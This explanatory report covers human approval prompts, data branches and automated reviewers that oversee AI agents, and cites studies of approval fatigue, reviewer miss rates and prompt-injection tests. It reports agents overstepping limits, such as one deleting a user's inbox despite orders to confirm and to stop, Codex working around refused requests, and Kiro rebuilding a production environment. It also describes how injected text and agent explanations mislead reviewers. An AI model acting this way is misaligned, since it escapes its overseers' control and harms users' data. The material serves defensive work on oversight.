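The agent's changes do not affect the business until they reach production, so somebody has to decide whether to merge them. The agent can run tests, but it may repeat its own mistake when it judges the results. A verifier checks only for problems its author anticipated. A person can review the list of changes if it is short enough to read carefully. Sheng and colleagues expect review to become the bottleneck, because agents can produce branches faster than people can check them.

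When a Replit user publishes an app, the platform compares the structure of the development and production databases and flags changes that could remove data. A renamed column can look like one column deleted and another added. Replit warns that unless the user confirms the rename when asked, publishing deletes the data in the old column.

Production may also have changed since the agent created the branch. Dolt handles this with a three-way merge, which compares the branch and production with the version they both started from. If only one side has changed a value, the merge keeps the change. If both sides have changed the same value in different ways, Dolt reports a conflict and someone must choose between them.

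A merge without conflicts can still produce a wrong record. Suppose the agent creates a branch at nine o'clock, sees that a payment has cleared and marks the invoice paid. At half past nine the bank reverses the payment, and a clerk records the reversal in production's payments table. The two changes are in different tables, so the merge goes through without a conflict, and production now shows the invoice as paid even though the payment was reversed. To catch this, the company has to run its checks on the merged result as well as on the branch, and block other changes to production until the merge is complete.

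### The accounts agent on a branch

Suppose the accounts agent works on a branch each day and the company merges it in the evening. In failure A, the agent obeys the forged email and changes the supplier's bank details, but only on the branch. That afternoon's payment run uses production data, so it pays the real supplier. In the evening the changed bank details stand out in the list of differences, and a clerk can phone the supplier before accepting them. As with read-only access, the agent's change is only a proposal until someone accepts it.

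In failure B, the payment to Marlow Print clears, and the agent marks a Marlow Paints invoice as paid on the branch. This change doesn't stand out, because the agent closes invoices all day. Whether the change is merged depends on what the merge check compares.

| Merge check | Result in failure B |
|---|---|
| The agent changed only the status column | Passes |
| Every changed invoice went from open to paid | Passes |
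| The number of closed invoices equals the number of cleared payments | Passes |
| The invoice and the payment have the same amount | Fails, unless the two suppliers' invoices happen to match |
| The invoice belongs to the supplier that received the payment | Fails |

Only the last check tests whether the agent picked the right supplier. Like a permission for a single task, it has to take the supplier's identity from the payment record rather than from the agent. A supplier number or bank account is preferable to a name, since the two suppliers' names look alike.

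## Human approval of each action

When a company merges a data branch, a person may review a whole day's changes at once. With an approval gate, the person decides sooner and more often, because the agent must wait for approval before each action. Gates also work for actions that a branch can't hold back, such as sending an email or a bank transfer. However, they protect the company only if the person recognises a dangerous request.

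### One request from start to finish

Suppose the accounts agent works behind a gate and wants to mark an invoice paid:

1. The model writes the tool call, and the agent's software checks it against a set of rules before running anything. A rule can allow the call, block it or require approval.
2. If the call needs approval, the software pauses the agent and shows a prompt. A basic prompt gives a short description of the action, and a fuller one adds the exact query or command.
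3. The person allows or refuses the call. Codex also lets the user approve that type of action for the rest of the session, according to OpenAI (2026).
4. If the person allows the call, the software runs it and passes the result to the model. It should run exactly what the person saw, and ask again if any part of the call has changed since.
5. The software can keep a record. Codex can export the user's instructions, the approval decisions, the results of tool calls and the network connections that its proxy allowed or refused.

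Products differ in when they ask for approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Codex asks when the agent needs to act outside its sandbox, among other cases.

The agent's software has to enforce the approval requirement, because a model may not follow an instruction to ask first. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

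A refusal blocks one call, but the agent still has its task and usually looks for another way to finish it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex stopped asking and continued by another route, and the developer couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want tools to let people rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. If a clerk refuses a change to a supplier's bank details, the agent shouldn't then ask a colleague to enter the same account number.

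Human approval also requires someone to be available to give it. When another program starts Claude Code unattended, Claude Code by default refuses any call that needs approval, unless the company has set up a rule or program to approve it. An accounts agent that runs overnight with this kind of approval requirement would either leave its updates unfinished or depend on approvals that someone set up in advance.

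### Actions, plans and finished changes

A person can approve an agent's work at different points, and each shows them something different.

| What the person approves | When | What they see | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | Just before it runs | A query, command or message | Harm that comes from several actions together |
| A plan | Before the work starts | The steps the agent intends to take | Anything the agent reads or gets wrong later |
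| A finished change | After the agent has made it | The difference between old and new | Effects that have already spread elsewhere |

When Claude Code presents a plan, the user can send it back with comments or approve it. After approving it, the user can either check each edit by hand or let a second model review the agent's actions. In another mode, the agent edits and deletes files in the project folder without asking, and the user reads the changes afterwards. The user therefore needs a way to restore deleted files.

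For the accounts agent, the equivalents are approving one database update, a plan to close every invoice with a cleared payment, and the evening merge of a branch. The merge review covers notices to suppliers only if the company also holds those until then.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a controlled test of whether people notice a dangerous request. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring.

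Partway through each session, the test replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the displayed text had changed.

Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command, and the rest approved it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

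With this many testers, chance could account for only about two percentage points either way. The bigger uncertainty is whether people would behave the same way at work. The testers weren't working on their own code and would have lost nothing if a command destroyed the project. A clerk handling real company payments might read more carefully. But people often take more care than usual when they know they are being evaluated.

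Some of the fall from 17% to 5% may also have come from differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the figures compare people who saw it early with people who saw it late. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when each tester would see it. If the timing wasn't random, those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

A poor result for the human testers also helped Anthropic's case for its own product, because it published the test while announcing that its automated reviewer would replace these prompts by default. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which a full comparison would need.

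### Approval in everyday use

In ordinary use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most prompts concern routine commands, and even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them, so the high rate doesn't prove that people aren't paying attention. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is probably part of the explanation, but rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for changes, so many rejections may have had nothing to do with safety.

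Users' settings are clearer evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules allowed a whole programming language, which in practice allows almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

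Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners about their habits. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer:

- 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully.
- 33.6% said they skim them.
- 20.6% said they approve by default.
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

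One interviewee said that approvals defeat the point of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the same survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than other requests. These are self-reports from volunteers, and people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. Nearly half of respondents said they read requests carefully, but fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers caught a clearly dangerous one.

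*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, such as reading secrets, running destructive commands and changing a production database's configuration. It found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The most common type, which 36% often approved this way, was access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, the last of which an accounts agent uses for nearly all its work.

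Developers who reviewed their agents' code carefully were not reliably careful when approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents probably doesn't make anyone careless, but the result gives a company little reason to expect warnings alone to fix the problem.

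Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions. If one of the others approves a harmful action by mistake, there may be no convenient record of the request or who approved it.

### How a permitted step completes a forbidden sequence

Even an attentive approver may not have the information to recognise a dangerous request. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, illustrate the problem with supplier invoices:

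1. A user asks an agent to reconcile the invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals.
2. A supplier's note contains planted text, which leads the agent to copy full invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
3. The agent asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent may send files, and the file name looks ordinary. The request is forbidden because of where the file came from, which a normal approval prompt doesn't show. Approving each action separately can't prevent this harm if every action looks acceptable on its own.

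Hossain and colleagues tested how much better people judge requests when they see more information about them. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, which gave 960 decisions.

| Interface | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
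| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the consequence view shows the user's original restriction word for word, along with the exact file and recipient. A statement above the buttons says that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the events on which that statement is based. The reviewer still has to compare the action with the restriction, because the view doesn't label the action a violation.

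Giving people the full log instead of a short description accounted for most of the improvement, cutting dangerous approvals by 22.5 percentage points. Rearranging the same facts around the consequence cut them by another 8.3 points, from 39 of 120 requests to 29. This second reduction is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimated it at 7.9 points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points fewer dangerous approvals to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 dangerous requests whether they saw the full log or the rearranged facts.

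With better information, people also took about twice as long to decide as they did with the short description, and they refused more harmless requests. Half the requests were malicious, which probably made the volunteers more suspicious than an approver who sees a dangerous request once a week. Hossain and colleagues expect approving out of habit to become the main risk when violations are rare.

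### 400 requests a day

These catch rates allow a rough calculation. Suppose a company's agents send 400 requests a day to an approval gate, and 1% of them, or four a day, are dangerous. The 1% is assumed for simple arithmetic, and the last column assumes that the approver's chance of catching one dangerous request doesn't depend on whether they catch the others.

| Share of dangerous requests caught | Caught per day | Approved per day | Days on which all four are caught |
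|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts) | 0.2 | 3.8 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 13.6% (Anthropic, overall) | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 2,900 |
| 17% (Anthropic, early in a session) | 0.7 | 3.3 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 45.0% (Hossain and colleagues, short description) | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1 in 24 |
| 75.8% (Hossain and colleagues, consequence view) | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1 in 3 |

If one person handles all 400 daily requests, and catches 17% of the dangerous ones among the first 50 and 5% among the other 350, they will catch about one dangerous request every four days and approve 15 in the same period. Dividing the work among eight people, with 50 requests each, would keep everyone near the 17% rate, but together they would still approve more than three dangerous requests a day.

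Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous prompt in a whole session, which is closer to normal work than the even mix of dangerous and safe prompts in Hossain and colleagues' study. The lower rates in the table are therefore a better guide when people must review many requests, although people responsible for real data might do better than the testers.

A company with fewer dangerous requests faces less risk, but its approver doesn't catch a larger share of them. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, the 400 daily requests include eight dangerous ones in a month of 20 working days. An approver who catches 13.6% of them, the overall rate, lets about seven through.

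Approvers who catch a large share of dangerous actions can also block useful work. People using the consequence view refused about 14% of harmless requests. At that rate, the company's approvers would refuse 56 correct actions a day while catching three dangerous ones.

### An approver who sees only the SQL

Suppose a clerk has to approve every change that the accounts agent makes, and the prompt shows only the database statement. In failure A, the agent has read the forged email and asks to run this:

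```sql
UPDATE suppliers SET bank_account = '40718826' WHERE id = 318;
```

A fraudulent change of bank details would look the same as a genuine one to the clerk approving it. The clerk can see that the account number will change, but not that the request came from an email or that nobody has phoned the supplier. A clerk who knows that bank changes are risky may stop to investigate, but one who has been approving invoice updates all morning may approve this change too.

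In failure B, the agent has confused Marlow Print with Marlow Paints and asks to run this:

```sql
UPDATE invoices SET status = 'paid' WHERE id = 5213;
```

The clerk is unlikely to catch this, because the statement doesn't name the supplier or mention a payment, and it differs from a correct request only in the invoice number. To catch it, the clerk would have to look up the invoice, find the payment and compare the suppliers, which is most of the work the agent was supposed to save.

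| What the prompt shows | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
| The SQL statement | An account number will change | An invoice will close |
| The supplier's name, with old and new values | Which supplier's money will go elsewhere | The invoice belongs to Marlow Paints |
| The records behind the request | The only evidence is an email | The payment went to Marlow Print |

If the underlying records are on screen, the clerk can catch failure B by noticing that the two names differ, but a tired clerk can easily miss the difference late in the day. Software that compares supplier numbers would be better at catching it. In failure A, even the full prompt can't show whether the email is genuine, so the clerk still has to phone the supplier.

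### The outage linked to Amazon's Kiro

In December 2025, an outage at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, became a test case for how much coding agents should do without review. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* relays a Financial Times report that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

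Amazon disputes much of this account. It blames user error, a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon calls the interruption brief, without giving its length, and says it received no customer inquiries about it. It also denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS.

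The Columbia group DAPLab nevertheless lists the outage as caused by an agent rebuilding a production environment by itself. The two explanations can both be true, because the damage required both a role with too much access and an agent that used it. As in the PocketOS deletion, the company could have prevented the outage by correcting the permissions, whatever the agent decided.

It isn't clear what part an approval prompt played. Amazon told TechRadar (*Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*) that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users configure which actions it can take. The engineers might have turned the prompts off, or approved the change without seeing what it would delete. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, also citing the Financial Times, reports that the tools had the same permissions as the operators and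 that no second person had to review their changes.

Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access. This helps because the reviewer, unlike someone answering an ordinary prompt, isn't in the middle of the task or waiting for the agent to finish it. The reviewer still needs to see what the change will do, and will also tire if the requests keep coming.

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes internal documents in which an executive wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. Press reports also described a new rule that senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied any such rule exists.

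Amazon said that only one of these incidents involved AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. An approver who relies on an agent's own explanation of its request can make the same mistake.

### Fewer prompts

Human approval may work better if software asks for it less often, because people can then give their attention to the few prompts that matter. The fall in Anthropic's catch rate during a session supports this. Sandboxes already remove many prompts from coding work, and permissions on tables can do the same for data by making some actions impossible. But fatigue can't be the only reason for these results, because people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

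In Yan's experiment, 113 people who work outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet. People who had to approve every action blocked only 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of overreaching actions that this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed those decisions until the prompts came. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw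 every action. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan included the time people spent setting them.

The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment, and its members saw only the requests that their own rules sent to them. People who had already written rules may also have felt safer. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that people automatically examine each request more closely when they receive fewer.

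People most often approved overreaching actions that seemed helpful. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. People might likewise approve an accounts agent's offer to "tidy up" a supplier's records.

A "never" rule, by contrast, worked every time because it left nothing to decide later, but people chose it for only 16 of the 140 rules. A company's administrator can make that choice for all users by withholding the permission from the agent.

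### Reviewing plans and changes

Approving a plan instead of each action gives the person fewer and more meaningful things to review. This is particularly useful for catching overreach. If the accounts agent plans to tidy the ledger by deleting every unmatched invoice, a manager can reject that step before it starts. The problem would be harder to recognise if the agent asked to delete each invoice separately.

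Approving a plan is much less useful against failures A and B. The manager would approve a plan to answer the day's supplier emails and update the records, because that is the agent's job. The agent opens the forged email and confuses the two suppliers only after the manager has approved the plan. In Claude Code, approving the plan can also switch off the prompts for the edits that follow, so the user may not get another chance to object.

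Reviewing the finished change lets the person compare old and new values. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect code changes in this way were also less likely to approve four types of sensitive action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and changes to production databases. This may be because a list of changes gives people something concrete to check, or because careful people tend to both inspect changes and scrutinise sensitive actions.

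### Better evidence

A prompt can also supply facts the approver would otherwise have to look up. Salerno and colleagues suggest showing whether and how an action can be undone, with stronger warnings for actions that can't. Their survey respondents wanted similar help, and 57.9% asked for lasting records or audit logs of what the agent had done.

These facts have to come from outside the agent. The PocketOS agent believed it was deleting test storage, so an approval prompt that repeated the agent's description would have misled the approver. The hosting company's system could have shown which volume held the production database.

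Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the calls an agent makes and tracks which files the agent derived from which sources, without using the agent's own account. If the agent reads raw invoice rows and then writes a report, the monitor lists those rows among the report's sources, even if the agent did not copy them into it. In a test, the monitor caught 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported six as unknown. A missed violation creates a new danger, because the approver may trust a reassuring summary more than a bare command.

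The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. With one small model, automatic blocking cut the malicious runs that caused unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100. Hossain and colleagues therefore suggest letting software decide the clear cases and sending the unknown ones to people, along with what evidence is missing.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, despite its testers' poor results. That advice makes sense if the changes are rare and the reviewer has time to investigate. The accounts company could require approval only for changes to bank details, perhaps a few a week, and keep the approval button disabled until the clerk records the phone call. Asking the same clerk to approve hundreds of invoice closures a day would help little.

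## Automated reviewers in place of people

People miss most dangerous requests when they have to answer many requests, so makers of coding agents have begun giving the job of approval to a second model. This automated reviewer allows or blocks an action before it runs. Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default for most Claude Code plans in August 2026 and now covers interactive sessions on every plan. OpenAI released a similar reviewer for Codex in April.

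A reviewer's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Judging a reviewer requires both rates, because one that blocked everything would have a miss rate of zero but a false-alarm rate of 100%.

### How auto mode decides

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to clean up old code branches, and the agent writes a command that deletes branches on a shared server. According to Anthropic, the command goes through these steps:

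1. Claude Code compares the command with any rules that the user or an administrator has set. Auto mode sets aside "allow" rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
2. If no rule applies, Claude Code allows read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder without review.
3. Almost everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands and connector calls that can change data. The reviewer first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
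4. If this first check flags the command, the same model considers the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.
5. If the second check also blocks the command, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, not a way round the block.

The reviewer should block this deletion, because the developer may have meant only the branches on their own computer. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the user can override most blocks by asking for the exact action, but cannot override a few rules, such as the one against sending confidential data outside.

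Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, and a person has to approve the next action. If an unattended run has nobody to ask, Anthropic's original design ended the run, but in the current version the agent carries on without the blocked action.

### What the reviewer reads

Auto mode's reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations because the agent could use them to persuade the reviewer to approve an action, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed.

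Claude Code also removes tool results from the reviewer's input, since planted text arrives in them. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to a web address, the reviewer isn't shown the file, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for the passwords to be sent. Separate probes scan the tool results and warn the agent about suspicious text.

When Anthropic also gave the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results, the reviewer became worse at spotting overreach, perhaps because a shorter record is easier to read. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the least overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

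When the results are hidden, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a query result or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against prompt injection. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that OpenAI made the opposite choice for Codex.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most actions that no rule or exemption already allows | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, and connector calls that need approval |
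| Tool results | Hidden | Included |
| Agent's explanations | Hidden | Messages to the user included, private reasoning hidden |
| Extra facts | A few that Claude Code adds, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work | The reviewer can run read-only checks, but rarely does |
| Repeated blocks | A person takes over after 3 in a row or 20 in total | The agent's turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 |

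### Error rates in March and April

Anthropic published its first error rates in March 2026. The real cases came from its own employees' use of Claude Code.

| Test cases | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

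The second check cut false alarms from about 850 to 40, but it also released some dangerous actions that the first check had caught. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which didn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history.

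OpenAI's figures are similar. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the Codex reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox and denied 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. It denied 99.3% of artificial prompt injections that tried to run code or send data out. That figure fell to 90.2% when the test also included deleting and tampering with data, the attacks that matter most to a system of record. Trębacz and colleagues say many of the extra misses weren't serious. They also found cases where someone could mislead the reviewer, and don't expect this kind of system to give firm guarantees.

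### The test on 128 ambiguous tasks

An independent test in April produced a far higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 software operations tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits were not. For example, a request might not specify which files the agent could delete or how much risk the user would accept. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

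Part of the gap comes from unreviewed actions. Of the agents' 253 changes, 93 were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. Such edits are usually easy to undo, but a file in the folder may control something outside it. On the other 160 changes, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

The choice of cases explains much of the remaining difference. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so a person had already recognised each one as a problem. The 128 tasks leave out the information needed to recognise the problem. Ji and colleagues say their test covers a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's figures. A manager who tells the accounts agent to sort out a supplier's complaint is making a request much like the ones in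 their test.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 128 tasks in November with newer versions of three products. The reviewers missed 54% of unauthorised actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets, but the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files.

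Calling that a reviewer's mistake is harsh, but the case shows an advantage of human approval, because the person who made the request may know limits they never wrote down.

Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to the requests and had each reviewer judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
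|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the reviewers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits in the request, none proposed an unauthorised action. However, these limits were complete because they came from the answer key, and a company that writes its own will leave some out.

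A stronger reviewer model did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second check and the product treats a missing verdict as a block. False alarms on 224 harmless actions rose from 23 to 134.

The earlier assessment of human approvers used 400 requests a day, four of them dangerous. At that rate, an automated reviewer that misses 17% of dangerous actions would let through about two every three days, and one that misses 54% would let through more than two a day. Anthropic's human testers would have let through about 3.5 a day.

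### The August comparison with people

In August, Anthropic reported that auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the company had shown to paid testers. The reviewer did as well late in a session as early on. These commands were clearly dangerous, which makes them easier to judge than a request with unstated limits.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, all from customers who had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

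This result fits the test with paid testers, but it is weaker evidence. Users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more mild incidents in auto mode, the share of serious ones would be smaller there even if the reviewer had prevented nothing.

Separately, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the reviewer with artificial examples of harmful behaviour. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the retest used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement didn't come only from learning the examples.

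### The Trajectory Labs injection test

Anthropic commissioned a further test from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator. The test ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. In each scenario, a successful attack would have caused harm such as fraud or data theft.

| Model and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Recent Claude models, permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
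| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, which left it almost nothing to stop, so the result is better evidence about the models than about auto mode. Codex's reviewer made a larger visible difference, cutting successful attacks by more than two-thirds. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser tools. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

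Ten runs of one scenario also provide less evidence than ten different scenarios. If the sample is counted as 72 scenarios, rather than as all the runs, a perfect score is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4% on new attacks of the same kind. Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month, a researcher named Rehberger reported attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in three or four of every five runs, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026). Those samples were tiny, but they show that the true failure rate isn't zero for every attack.

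### Adding a person to the automated reviewer

A company could run an action only if both the model and a person allow it. The benefit can be calculated from Anthropic's 1,053 commands. The automated reviewer caught 800 commands that people missed, and people caught 6 that it missed, which determines how many both caught and how many both missed.

| | Person caught it | Person missed it | Total |
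|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer caught it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer missed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding the person cuts the misses from 116 to 110, or from 11.0% to 10.4% of the commands. People caught 13.6% of all the commands, so they would have caught about 16 of the model's 116 misses if their errors had been unrelated to the model's. They caught 6, so the commands that the model missed seem to have been harder for people too.

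Careful experts could add much more than the testers, who were answering prompts in the middle of another task and saw only the text of the command. An administrator who knows the production database and has ten minutes to look into a request could notice problems that the model and a hurried tester would both miss. If such a person caught half of the model's 116 misses, 58 would remain instead of 110. However, a person who trusts the automated reviewer may stop looking closely.

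A second automated reviewer can do more harm than good. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, had models judge 1,215 access requests whose correct answers came from standard permission software. The best model wrongly approved one request. A second model with veto power blocked that request but also rejected 171 legitimate ones.

Jing and colleagues also warn against counting every block as a good decision. In one set-up, a small model gave no usable answer to about three-quarters of the 160 requests, and the software blocked all of those. Counting prevented actions would have made the model look like a strict reviewer, even though it had not judged most of the requests.

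### Columbia's tests on data rules

Many rules about company data depend on where a value came from. Under US tax law, for example, a business can generally deduct only 50% of the cost of a meal. DAPLab tested whether two frontier models could enforce that rule on an agent that copies receipts into a table of expenses. It gave each model the rule, the agent's query and the results, and asked whether the query broke the rule. At each of several levels of reasoning effort, each model judged ten queries, five of which broke the rule.

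The best accuracy was 50%, the same as tossing a coin. GPT-5.5 reached this by rejecting every query, which gave it no misses and a false-alarm rate of 100%. A reviewer that rejects everything is useless whatever the sample size, but ten queries are too few to estimate accuracy precisely. Five right answers are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

A larger test used 13 queries from TPC-H, a standard database benchmark about orders and suppliers. The rules were simple, such as keeping the average quantity below 30. Ang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 the query, the rule and the first 100 rows of the result, and the models had an F1 score of only 0.4. A checker would get that score if it caught 40% of the violations and 40% of its objections were correct. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) adds that the test ran each query five times, with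 between one and 32 rules to check.

The Columbia group develops a competing way to enforce such rules. Newer models would probably apply the rules better, but they would still need the relevant data. A query may add up thousands of order lines and return one total for each region, and a reviewer can't work out the average quantity from those totals. In the tax test, the category "meal" is in the receipts table, while the deduction goes into the expenses table, so a reviewer has to match each expense with its receipt before it can apply the rule.

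The same difficulty arises with single tool calls. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a shopping agent to buy another shirt like an earlier one. An advertisement in an email leads the agent to buy diet pills as well. The purchase call contains only a product number, with nothing to show whether that number came from the user's past orders or from the advertisement.

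### The accounts agent under automated review

Suppose auto mode reviews the accounts agent, and the user has asked the agent to answer supplier emails and close invoices whose payments have cleared. In failure A, the agent tries to replace a supplier's bank details. The reviewer may well block this, because the user never mentioned bank details. But if the agent's standing instructions include recording changes of bank account, the call looks authorised, and the reviewer cannot check whether the email is genuine. The company can set a rule that always sends this tool call to a person, since Claude Code applies such rules before it runs the reviewer.

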